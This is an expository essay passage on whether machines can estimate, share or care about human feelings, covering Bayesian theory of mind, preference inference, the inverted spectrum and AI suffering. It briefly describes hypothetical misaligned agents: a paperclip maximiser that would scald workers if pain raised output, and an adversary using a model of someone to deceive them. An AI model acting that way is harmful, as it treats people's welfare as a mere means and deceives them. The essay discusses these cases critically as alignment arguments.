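People seem to perform something like this calculation when they watch others. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a Bayesian model of it and compared its inferences with people's. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees a Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food. Most people infer that he wanted Mexican food and hoped to find the Mexican truck, although none appears in the scene.

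For a single action, the model's calculation is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The model starts with a prior over what the student might believe and want and how the trucks might be parked. It determines which part of the map he can see from where he stands, updates his beliefs as a rational person would, and then calculates how likely he would be to take this step given those beliefs and desires. In the model, each step takes a little effort, and he usually takes the best available action but sometimes takes a worse one. Baker and colleagues set how often he does so by fitting one number to the participants' answers.

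In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 short animations of this kind and rated how much the walker liked each truck and what he had first believed about the hidden spot. In the second, 176 people saw only the walker's path and had to work out where three food carts stood by inferring what he must have seen. Baker and colleagues also tested three weaker models. One assumed that the walker always knew where everything was, another assumed that walking took no effort, and the third predicted ratings directly from features of the motion, without representing mental states. The table gives each model's correlation with average human judgements on scenarios not used to fit it.

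| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, but the motion-cue model matched it on beliefs. Baker and colleagues reply that the cue model's belief predictions mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation within either. They also had to fit the cue model separately to each experiment, with 10 weights for the first and 48 for the second. That is a fair point in favour of the full model, but the result for beliefs still shows that, at least in a narrow setting, a system with no representation of anybody's mind can closely imitate a judgement about what someone believes.

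These correlations measure agreement with other observers, so the experiments are good evidence about how people estimate states. They don't test empathic accuracy, because the walker was a cartoon triangle with no beliefs to compare the estimates with. The study also left out five scenarios because a rational walker would not have behaved that way. Baker and colleagues accept that people may overestimate how rational others are. If so, a model could match human judgements and still be wrong about human minds.

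The triangle's tastes were also unrelated to those of the people watching. In a brain-imaging study, *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) tested what observers do when another's tastes differ from their own. Participants learned about slot machines that dispensed foods by watching the choices of agents whose food preferences were either like or unlike theirs. A model in which participants worked out what the machines dispensed explained their behaviour better than one in which they copied the choices. Copying an agent who liked foods they disliked would have led them to choose badly.

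Extending such a model from lunch to pain isn't straightforward, because geometry gives a simple rule for what a person can see from a given place, but no comparable rule predicts how much a scald on the palm hurts a particular person. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, which adapts the approach to social emotions, notes that emotions require richer hidden states and more computation than actions do.

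### Estimating a mistaken picture of the world

Someone who grips a scalding mug firmly may not mind heat, or may have believed that the coffee was cold. An observer who assumes that the person sees the world correctly will choose the first explanation, and one aim of inverse rational control is to avoid that mistake. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an animal acts rationally according to its own model of the world, which may be flawed, and calls such behaviour rational but not optimal. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning estimates only the animal's rewards, whereas inverse rational control estimates both its rewards and its model of the world.

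In this set-up, an experimenter can record the true state of the world and everything the animal does, but not what it senses. The experimenter knows the world's true parameters, φ, and wants to find the parameters of the animal's own picture of the world, θ. The animal's parameters cover how it thinks its movements work, how noisy its senses are and what it finds rewarding.

The method first trains a neural network to act well for any value of θ, which in effect produces a family of agents with different misconceptions. The experimenter then makes a first guess at θ. Using this guess, the algorithm samples what the animal might have sensed at each moment and computes the belief each sample would have produced. It scores how likely the animal's recorded actions were under those beliefs, adjusts θ to raise the score, and repeats until the score stops improving.

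Kwon and colleagues tested this on a task called "catching fireflies". A target blinks once on the ground in a virtual world and disappears, and the agent must steer to where it was. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to track its position from the apparent flow of the ground beneath it. After 500 trials, the estimated parameters closely matched the true ones. But all the agents were simulated, and they were rational in the way the method assumes. The match therefore shows that the method can recover an agent's parameters when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for a monkey or a person.

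Researchers have applied similar reasoning to human perception. In experiments where people follow a moving target with a mouse, *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* aims to estimate how uncertain a person is about the target's position, how effortful they find it to move, and where their understanding of the task is wrong. These are facts about a person's perceptual state in the strict sense. However, they describe how imprecise the person's perception is over many trials, whereas a robot in a kitchen would often need to know what somebody feels right now.

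### The empathetic agent in active inference

Active inference is a theory that perception, learning and action all serve to maximise the evidence for an agent's model of the world. Roughly, the agent acts so that what it senses fits its model, which includes how it would like things to be. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) uses this theory to define an empathetic agent as one that models the other agents in its world and their mental states, as well as the objects. On this definition, an agent is capable of empathy if it has beliefs about another's mental state.

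This is cognitive empathy only, so the plate-stacking robot qualifies.

The agent forms such beliefs by inferring what the other senses and does, assuming that the other acts to achieve some objective, and working backwards from these. Da Costa and colleagues note that this is much easier if the agent assumes "you are like me", because it can then use its model of itself as its model of the other. The assumption fails when the other's model has a different structure, as a pupil's may differ from a teacher's. The agent must then learn that structure too, an ability that Da Costa and colleagues say remains to be developed.

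Their agent can also seek better evidence, because it chooses actions that minimise the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the outcomes it expects and those it prefers. Ambiguity is high when its observations would leave it unsure of the underlying state. A robot that can't tell whether a person was burned or startled therefore has a reason to ask them what happened, even if its preferences don't include helping.

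The definition leaves that wish out, and Da Costa and colleagues say plainly that empathy in this sense doesn't guarantee benevolence, since an adversary could use a good model of somebody to deceive them. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, turned the missing motive into a separate number, λ, which sets how much weight an agent gives to its partner's outcomes:

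G_social = (1 − λ) · G_self + λ · G_other

The agent tries to minimise each G, which it calculates from its forecast of what the partner will do next. The agents played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. An agent with λ at zero that expects cooperation with probability *q* earns an average of 3*q* by cooperating in a single round and 1 + 4*q* by defecting. Defection is better whatever *q* is, so a more accurate forecast gives the agent no reason to cooperate. With these payoffs, cooperation becomes the better choice only when λ exceeds (1 + *q*)/5, which is between 0.2 and 0.4 depending on *q*.

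The many-round simulations were consistent with this. When Albarracin and colleagues let selfish agents learn about their partners' hidden dispositions, cooperation hardly increased. It lasted only when both agents gave enough weight to each other's outcomes. When one cared much more than the other, the less caring agent exploited its partner. The simulations can't show where such concern might come from, because the experimenters set the weight, λ, by hand.

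### Why perfect prediction leaves a person's goals open

All these methods assume that people are roughly rational, either about the real world or about the world as they see it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. Their observer already knows the person's policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching the person further would teach it nothing.

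They then divide the person into a reward function, *R*, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer knows that *p*(*R*) = π and has to work out *R*.

It can't, and the proof takes a line. Pick any reward function at all, and pair it with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. That pair fits the behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. For the person who snatches a hand from a hot mug, the possible explanations include these:

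- The person dislikes burns and is good at avoiding them.
- The person loves burns and reliably does the opposite of what would bring them about.
- The person wants nothing, and simply moves like that.
- The person wants, at each moment, to make exactly the movement they make.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out the last three explanations, absurd as they look, by preferring the simplest one that fits. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to generate π, and the third and fourth explanations need hardly anything more. The second is only slightly longer than the first because it just adds a minus sign to both the reward and the planner. A preference for simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish a person's goals from their opposite. A robot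 that made this error would predict the person's every move correctly but try to give them what they want to avoid, such as another scalding mug.

The sensible explanation may even be one of the longer ones, because it has to specify people's errors in detail to separate them from what people want. For example, it has to specify why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with argument. The whole result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true explanation was the shortest, although they would need to know that explanation already to do so.

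Researchers already knew of milder versions of this problem. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) repeats the standard warning that a reward of zero everywhere can explain any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. If a person acts optimally, an observer can remove much of the ambiguity by watching them in enough different environments. If the observer does not know how rational the person is, more environments may not help.

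People work out what others want all the time and tend to agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. Agreement doesn't prove that the assumptions are correct, but people have some reason to trust them, since the people they judge are built much like themselves.

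The simulation approach can therefore help by supplying a normative assumption. A robot makes one when it assumes that people want what its own feeling-like objective would make it want, and that they pursue it in much the way it would. Bennett's later procedure makes one too when it keeps the goals that the observer would itself prefer. Such an assumption can pick out one explanation where simplicity can't. But it is only as reliable as the robot's resemblance to the person, and the robot could predict the person's behaviour perfectly even if the assumption were wrong.

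### What can narrow the possibilities

In the burn and startle example, suppose the robot can measure the temperature of each mug and note whether a door slammed. Among people who pulled back from a cool mug after a slam, it finds that 10% ran cold water. Among those who pulled back from a scalding mug in a quiet room, 80% did. The overall rate was 31%, so the share of burns, *x*, must satisfy 0.8*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.31, which gives *x* = 0.3. The robot now has every number it needs and can reject the alternative explanation, in which startled people are the ones who tend to run cold water.

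It still had to assume that scalding mugs burn people and cool ones don't, and that people respond the same way whether the two causes come separately or mixed together. Physiology supports the first assumption well, except for people with numb hands. But no experiment of this kind affects Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the observer in their proof already knows what the person would do with every possible mug. The experiment shows that heat causes the trip to the sink, but concluding that the person minds the heat requires a further assumption. A modest one would be enough, such as that people are usually competent at simple, familiar tasks like putting down something that hurts.

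Asking the person is easier. "That burned my hand" distinguishes a burn from a startle better than a rush to the sink does, and a report can reveal pain that the person's other behaviour hides. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speech is also an action, and someone who loved burns could still complain about them if the process that turned their preferences into actions were perverse enough. A report therefore helps only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say and know their own states well enough to describe them. This assumption is reasonable for someone who burns a hand while cooking with friends, but weaker for a patient who exaggerates to get treatment or a soldier who plays down an injury. It doesn't help with babies, because they can't describe what they feel.

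The observer could also examine the internal processes that produce the behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice plays poker with Bob, holds a very strong hand, and calls. She might want his money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he held the better cards. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, a reader could tell which was true by checking whether the code estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but would still have to be sure that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really stood for that. Nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain, so the observer faces Harnad's symbol grounding problem again.

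### The inverted spectrum

According to an old argument, even an observer with honest reports, well-chosen experiments and sound assumptions about what people want could not tell whether two people experience colours the same way. In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the philosopher John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so they would sort flowers in the same way and never discover the difference.

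The argument works because a swap can leave every relation among experiences unchanged. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be how different two colours look to a person. If a rearrangement *f* satisfies *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) = *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair, then someone whose experiences are rearranged by *f* will make the same judgements of similarity as before. Researchers have measured relations of this kind for colour. An observer could learn all of them, including that orange looks closer to red than to green, and still not know what red is like for that person.

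The philosopher C. L. Hardin argued that colour experience is too asymmetrical for such a swap to go unnoticed. Dark yellow looks brown, which strikes people as almost a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue, so a person with yellow and blue swapped ought to describe dark surfaces oddly. This is a strong reply to simple inversions, because in a structure with no symmetries, no experience could fill another's place. But knowing an experience's place in the structure may not amount to knowing its quality. A defender of the argument can suppose that another creature has wholly unfamiliar qualities arranged in the same asymmetrical pattern.

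Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a person's perception, thought and behaviour. On this view, two people's experiences are the same if they have the same causes and effects and the same similarities to each person's other experiences. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, himself a functionalist about most of the mind, raised a difficulty by imagining a person whose colour experiences are swapped overnight. She wakes to find that grass looks red, says so, and over the years adapts until she speaks and acts as she did before. It seems that she could still remember the change. Daniel Dennett answered that even she couldn't tell whether her experiences had changed or something had altered her memories of how grass used to look. He saw no reason to believe in a difference that nobody, including the person herself, could ever detect. His opponents reply that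 a difference may be real without being detectable.

The argument works less well for pain than for colour. The equivalent case would be a person who flinches from a scald, complains about it and remembers it with dread, but to whom it feels the way a warm bath feels to others. Such a person is hard to imagine, because much of what makes pain painful seems to be that people want it to stop. If so, the relations an observer can recover include most of what matters about pain, though perhaps not whether a burn feels the same to two people who both hate it.

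People can also infer what others feel from their shared biology. Human eyes, nerves and brains are very similar, so the same burn probably doesn't feel entirely different to two ordinary people. This inference is not certain, but most people rely on it without hesitation. It is much weaker when a robot uses its own damage signal to judge what a burn feels like, because the robot has neither human nerves nor a human brain.

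## Philosophical arguments over whether empathy requires feeling

Some philosophers and psychologists argue that if a robot feels nothing when its damage signal rises, it could never empathise, however accurately it estimated what people feel. They may think that nobody can know what pain is like without having felt it, or that nobody can care about another's pain without having feelings. Either claim could be true without the other, since a robot might know all about scalds and be indifferent to them, or work to prevent scalds without knowing what they feel like.

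### The argument from medicine

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI in medicine is impossible, unethical or both. They accept that AI could become good at cognitive empathy, and they object only to its use where patients need care. Their argument for impossibility runs roughly as follows:

1. Clinical empathy means imagining what a particular moment feels like to a particular patient, with one's own emotions as a guide.
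2. Its medical benefits depend on the patient sensing, at the time, that the clinician is following them emotionally.
3. People don't arrive at this kind of imagining by inference. Emotional resonance with the other person prompts it and guides it.
4. An AI system can only represent cases and apply rules or inferences to them.
5. An AI system therefore can't have clinical empathy.

The evidence for the benefits comes from studies of doctors and patients. Patients often begin with a hint, such as saying anxiously that a headache kept coming back, and they say more only if the doctor seems to grasp why it matters. Patients fail to follow about half of all medical recommendations. They are more likely to comply if they trust the doctor, and they trust doctors who seem genuinely worried about worrying things. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they heard their diagnosis coped better afterwards.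 But all of this concerns what patients perceive, so a doctor who felt nothing but was very good at following a patient's changes of mood might get the same results.

Montemayor and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that empathy isn't inference. Saying "my head aches" expresses pain, much as wincing does. The speaker hasn't checked any evidence first, but would need evidence to say that Jones is sad. Montemayor and colleagues conclude that people don't understand others by matching outward signs to a record of their own inner states. They add that empathy means imagining how things are for the other person, not how one would feel in the same situation.

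Both points count against a robot that deliberately reasons by analogy with itself. They count less against Bennett and Maruyama's mirror symbol, which would activate at the sight of a recoiling hand without any reasoning at that moment. The robot has to learn beforehand which observed states match which felt states, but people may have to learn this too.

The premise about what AI systems can do is the weakest. Montemayor and colleagues consider "empathy*", a substitute that produces the same results as empathy without any resonance. They reply that an AI system has no intention to help, so it can identify what a patient needs only by accident. But "accident" seems the wrong word for a system that training has made reliable. A stronger objection is that the reliability depends on what the system was trained to do. A system trained to satisfy patients would serve them well only as long as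 what satisfied them was also good for their health. This is a reason to choose the objective carefully, but it doesn't show that no objective would work.

Montemayor and colleagues also deny that their argument depends on consciousness. They say that a person giving empathy needs no particular qualitative feeling, only to be an emotional being who attends to the other person, and that even a conscious machine would lack the right motives. Their case therefore rests mainly on the claim about motives. In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, Montemayor (2023) later allowed that a future AI might have genuine attention, and with it autonomy, without subjective experience, though he still thought such experience might be fundamental to some kinds of moral experience. If he is right about attention, then the lack of it, one of the obstacles raised in 2021, is a limit of particular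 machines and not of AI in principle.

### What someone who has never felt pain could know

Two thought experiments, neither of them about machines, are the best-known support for the knowledge claim. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that someone could learn everything about how a bat's brain processes echoes without knowing what echolocation is like for the bat. Imagining oneself flying at dusk and catching insects doesn't help, because it only suggests what it would be like for a human to behave that way. Nagel thought people could take up one another's points of view because they are similar enough.

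In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red.

A robot that had read everything about burns but had never felt pain would be in Mary's position. From inside her room, Mary could use a brain scan to tell that someone was seeing red, and could predict which tomatoes they would pick. The robot could likewise know that a person's palm hurts, roughly how badly, for how long, and what would relieve it. It would lack only the knowledge of what the pain is like. That gap matters to anyone who reserves "empathy" for understanding a feeling from the inside, but the robot could still estimate the person's state.

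The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that when Mary sees red, she gains abilities, such as being able to imagine and recognise the colour, rather than a new fact. If they are right, the robot lacks a skill. The skill could be useful, because a person who has been burnt can imagine being burnt while holding a baby, and may realise something that no textbook mentions. The robot might or might not reach the same conclusion in another way.

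Even if the knowledge claim is true, it requires only past experience. Mary could go back to her room and still know what red is like, and a doctor who once broke a leg can know what that is like while feeling well. The claim therefore doesn't show that an empathiser must share the other person's pain at the time. Researchers have also tested how well people born unable to feel pain judge it in others.

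### Whether caring requires feeling

Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), imagined a man whose sorrows have extinguished all his sympathy, but who still helps others because he thinks it is his duty. Many readers find him cold. Albarracin and colleagues' simulated agents began to cooperate once the experimenters gave enough weight to their partners' outcomes, though nothing in the agents resembled pain. If caring means reliably promoting another's good for its own sake, it doesn't seem to require feeling.

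People who defend the motive claim usually mean something more by care. *Why care resists coding* (2026) describes it as an embodied, emotional practice that rests on mutual vulnerability. A nurse can fall ill too, and she has to answer for what she does. The essay mainly criticises AI that replaces clinicians, and its claims concern medical AI as companies currently design it. A robot with feeling-like objectives would have something at stake, though only in a thin sense, because events could go badly as measured by those objectives.

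A functionalist would question whether such a robot lacks feelings. If pain is whatever state results from damage, distracts the sufferer and makes it protect the injured part, then anything in such a state is in pain. Lewis made the point with an imaginary Martian whose mind runs on hydraulics. Pinching the Martian's skin fills small cavities in his feet with fluid, but he groans, is distracted and tries to make you stop, so it is hard to deny that he is in pain.

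Montemayor and colleagues cite the sociologist Sherry Turkle's slogan that simulated intelligence may be intelligence but simulated emotion can't be emotion. Functionalists would answer that a damage signal need not be a simulation. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a signal that makes the robot stop stacking plates and guard its gripper has real effects. The philosopher Ned Block objected that the citizens of a large country could, in principle, use radios to pass signals in the same pattern as the neurons in a brain, and it seems very strange to say that the country would then be in pain. Some functionalists accept that it would, while others require a closer match to how brains work.

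The functionalist's test also depends on how much of pain's role a machine has to reproduce. Human pain affects heart rate, memory, mood and sleep as well as movement. A number that only controls a gripper fills only a small part of that role, so the kitchen robot could fail this test too.

### What people lose when they learn that nobody felt anything

The psychologist Anat Perry, in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), started by observing that people like empathetic messages until they learn that an AI wrote them. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, describe her two explanations. The first is that people who know an AI wrote the words can no longer sense that anyone shares their pain or joy. The second is that a person's empathy is a sign that the recipient matters to that person, because it takes time and emotional effort, which people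 have in limited amounts and an AI does not have to give up.

Perry has since developed the second explanation in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), which proposes that real empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment, and that this effect weakens when empathy becomes easy to give or automated. The reasoning is Bayesian. Suppose a committed friend would stay on the phone for two hours with probability 0.8, and a less committed one with probability 0.2. If both kinds are equally likely to begin with, a two-hour call raises the probability of commitment from 0.5 to 0.8. A chatbot that talks warmly to everybody for as long as they like gives no such evidence, so the probability stays at 0.5.

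This argument requires an agent to choose to give something up, but not to feel anything. If the kitchen robot had one hour of battery left and spent it comforting somebody, it would show that the person had priority over the plates, even if the robot felt nothing. A being that felt everyone's pain without effort would give no sign that any one person mattered more to it than another.

Tagesson and Stenseke object that Perry makes the value of empathy depend too much on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes in it, and attitudes to AI may change. They also cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathetic and readier to hug someone from another group. The people they hugged would hardly think less of them for believing that empathy is unlimited. This doesn't quite answer Perry, because a hug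 still takes time and some courage, whatever the hugger believes about empathy. Tagesson and Stenseke also suggest an AI that puts its own user before everybody else. It could show that the user had priority, but the company would have assigned that priority and would give the next customer the same.

The 2024 letter *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?*, by Shteynberg, Halpern, Perry, Montemayor, Fairweather and five others, is about what a recipient loses on learning that an AI feels nothing. A woman might confide in a chatbot for a year while her father is dying, believing that it grieves with her, and then learn that it doesn't. The comfort was real at the time, but she loses the belief that somebody was sad with her, and perhaps her trust in the next kind message she receives. Somebody who had known all along wouldn't suffer this loss, though they might have been less comforted.

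That is one reason Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, insist that companies tell users what they are talking to. They ask whether AI's expressions of empathy do people good, leaving aside whether AI can empathise. When they tried prompts based on classic psychology experiments, ChatGPT expressed as much empathy for strangers as for others, didn't tire, treated different groups alike, and declined to favour a person it had expressed empathy for over others with a fairer claim. These were informal trials of a 2023 chatbot and provide little evidence about how recipients feel. Inzlicht and colleagues also worry that endless warmth could make ordinary human sympathy seem grudging, and that unconditional support could encourage people to behave badly.

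This challenges the claim that anything short of real empathy is unethical, but not the claim that empathic AI is impossible. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Montemayor and colleagues allow that competent patients might knowingly use an AI as a "smart journal" that gives feedback on their emotions. They object to calling this empathy because hospitals under financial pressure could then use the word to justify fewer hours of human care.

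How much feeling matters also depends on the setting. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so the objection that AI can't feel sets a stricter standard than the profession normally uses. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes tasks where an assistant need only give practical help from mental health therapy and long-term treatment of chronic illness, where patients need to feel that someone truly cares about them. A machine can honestly say "that looks painful" in any of these settings, but *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) points out that a response implying the AI shares the patient's experience is untrue, however well it is worded.

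### Whether a good model of pain would start to hurt

If sharing feelings does matter, a machine may not start doing it just because it understands people well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made this argument in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). He uses "empathy" for predicting other minds by making one's own brain behave like theirs, and "sympathy" for smiling when others smile and hurting when they hurt. He argues that humans have to predict each other this way because a brain is too complicated to understand from scratch, and everyone has a similar one to use as a model. Sympathy was then a short evolutionary step, because the mirroring machinery already existed and an animal that winced when its relatives or allies winced would help them in many situations.

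An AI wouldn't need the machinery. It could run a separate model of the person, perhaps using quite different algorithms, and keep the results away from its own goals. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. With *o* for its observations, *s* for a person's state and *a* for an action, it would choose the action with the highest value of:

Σₛ P(*s* | *o*) · E[paperclips | *a*, *s*]

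The formula includes the person's pain, and the agent may estimate it very accurately, but the pain affects the agent's choice only through its effect on how many paperclips are made. The agent will fetch cold water if burnt workers make fewer paperclips, but it would heat the mugs to hurt them if pain made them work faster.

This shows that a machine could understand pain without minding it, but not what will happen in a machine that learns its values through training. Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* claims that feeling others' emotions as one's own comes by default from how mammalian brains are built, and that evolution only had to extend and adjust it. As the title suggests, the idea is that an animal learns to predict reward and punishment from its own internal representations. Its representation of another animal's injury overlaps with its representation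 of its own injury, so the prediction of punishment carries over.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), the neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that the carried-over response won't last, because a learned like or dislike survives only if it keeps predicting real reward. A small calculation shows how the response could fade. Suppose the robot predicts its damage signal by adding two weights, one for "a limb has been burnt" and one for "the limb is mine". It has seen only its own burns, each worth −1, so it has settled on −0.5 for each weight. The first time a person is burnt, the robot predicts −0.5 for itself, but nothing happens to it. If it responds to an error by shifting every weight it used by half the error, the weight for any burnt limb moves to −0.25. The robot then underestimates its own next burn by 0.25, so both weights shift by 0.125, to −0.375 for "a limb has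 been burnt" and −0.625 for "the limb is mine". Each such round removes a quarter of the robot's response to other people's burns. After ten rounds less than 6% is left, although the robot may be as good as ever at recognising a burnt person.

Byrnes describes brains, which learn all the time. A robot that learned only from its own burns and then stopped learning would keep its −0.5, so engineers might produce some sharing by accident. Further training around people would remove it.

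### Byrnes's account of how people come to mind

Since people's sympathy doesn't fade in this way, Byrnes (2024) thinks that something must keep rewarding it. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex and the amygdala, and a part that evolution has largely wired in advance, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The prewired part supplies rewards and punishments. The symbol grounding problem arises here too, because the prewired part has no direct access to the meaning of anything the cortex has learned, so it can't detect on its own whether a friend is unhappy.

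Byrnes proposes that the brain solves it in four steps:

1. Prewired detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of moving, and switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person".
2. Other circuits learn which thoughts go with that signal, so it can also come on when the person is absent.
3. The prewired part controls what the brain attends to and when it learns. It can therefore consult a learned prediction without letting the result change that prediction.
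4. When the signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. If the cortex produces a feeling at that moment, the prewired part treats it as the other person's.

The third step would prevent the fading in the robot. The robot would learn what burns are like only from its own gripper, and would use that knowledge without revising it when it saw a person's hand.

The result then becomes a real reward or punishment, *r*. Byrnes writes no equation, but the idea amounts to *r* = *f* · *g* · *v*, where *v* is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, *f* is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and *g* grows with how important the person seems. A friend's pain is therefore unpleasant and an enemy's is enjoyable. The signal for "thinking of another person" also partly provides the self-other distinction that Bennett and Maruyama required but didn't supply.

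Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the learned predictions, fairly confident about the other two steps, and much less confident about the circuit for compassion and spite, which he calls speculative. He doesn't know where in the hypothalamus the signal for another person would be, though he suggests how experimenters could look for it. His account still shows what a designer would have to add to an accurate model of someone's pain for the machine to mind that pain.

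The addition also has unwelcome effects. A robot with this circuit could avoid punishment by helping the burnt person, but also by looking away, or by coming to see the person as an enemy, as unimportant, or as not really suffering. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and that they keep attending to suffering friends partly because they enjoy being the sort of person others admire for it. Copying only the part of the circuit that responds to others' pain might leave out much of what makes the circuit useful.

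### Bloom's objection to sharing

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that people would often do more good if they shared others' feelings less. He recommends compassion that doesn't involve sharing those feelings. He compares affective empathy to a spotlight because it picks out people who are nearby, attractive or similar to oneself. It is also a poor guide when numbers matter, because a thousand people's suffering doesn't feel a thousand times worse than one person's. In an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants heard about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Those asked to imagine her feelings were more likely to move her up the list, ahead of children with a stronger claim.

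Byrnes agrees with Bloom that sympathy can lead someone to help one person at another's expense, or to make a person feel better now and worse later. In the equation above, much of the partiality comes from *f* and *g*, which a designer could set to the same value for everybody. Empathy's insensitivity to the number of people suffering would be harder to fix, because a robot that simulates one person at a time would have nothing like the feeling of a thousand burns and would have to count them instead.

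One reply to Bloom is that the limits of empathy may partly reflect choice. Inzlicht and colleagues, who include Bloom, cite evidence that people avoid empathising because it takes mental effort, so people might extend their empathy further if they wanted to. People also sometimes need partiality. A frightened patient, for example, probably wants a doctor who is worried about her in particular. But none of this shows that a machine needs to share pain to help. The simplest design would estimate people's states and give weight to their welfare, with no pain signal.

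### If the robot really did suffer

That design also avoids the risk of creating a machine that suffers. If a machine without feelings can't empathise, the obvious remedy is to build one with feelings, which may then suffer. If Bennett is right that experience begins with a first-order self, an agent built to his specification would feel pain from its own burns and, if it shared people's pain, from theirs too.

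The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Artificial Suffering* (2021), called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that nobody has a theory for determining which machines would be conscious, so engineers might create suffering without noticing. Because software is easy to copy, one mistake could produce an enormous number of suffering systems. He considers the losses from delaying the research modest by comparison.

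Metzinger also lists conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious and have a model of itself. Some of its states must be bad for it, and it must be unable to recognise those states as representations. A robot designed to empathise would partly meet two of these conditions, because it needs to distinguish itself from others and it has a signal that it acts to keep low.

In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case a digital damage signal would cause no pain. He still thinks nobody should try to build a conscious machine, because he might be wrong. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas instead propose allowing researchers to develop conscious AI, but only in stages, with safeguards, and if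 the work helps people understand such systems and prevent their suffering. Their proposal is a sensible response to the ignorance that worries Metzinger, because a complete ban could also stop research that might end that ignorance. But it relies on voluntary commitments and does little about companies that aren't studying consciousness and create it by accident.

Another reply would be to build agents that feel only degrees of pleasure, but removing negative rewards may not be enough. In a standard reinforcement learning problem that never ends, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ, adding a constant *c* to every reward adds *c*/(1 − γ) to the value of every course of action. The ranking stays the same, so the agent behaves as before. An engineer could turn a scale from −10 to 0 into one from 0 to 10 without changing the robot's behaviour. If the robot was suffering before, it is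 hard to see why the new numbers would help. Whether a state is bad for the robot would have to depend on something else, such as how it disrupts everything the robot is doing.

Human sympathy doesn't settle which machines matter morally. Byrnes points out that people have been indifferent to slaves and can feel sorry for teddy bears. He cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA, as a case of misplaced concern. Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that people can't empathise with ChatGPT on the standard accounts of empathy, because it has no interests, values or knowledge for them to share. The argument would be weaker for a robot with feeling-like objectives, since one that works to limit damage to itself at least appears to have an interest in not being burnt.

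## Human experiments and clinical cases on sharing other people's states

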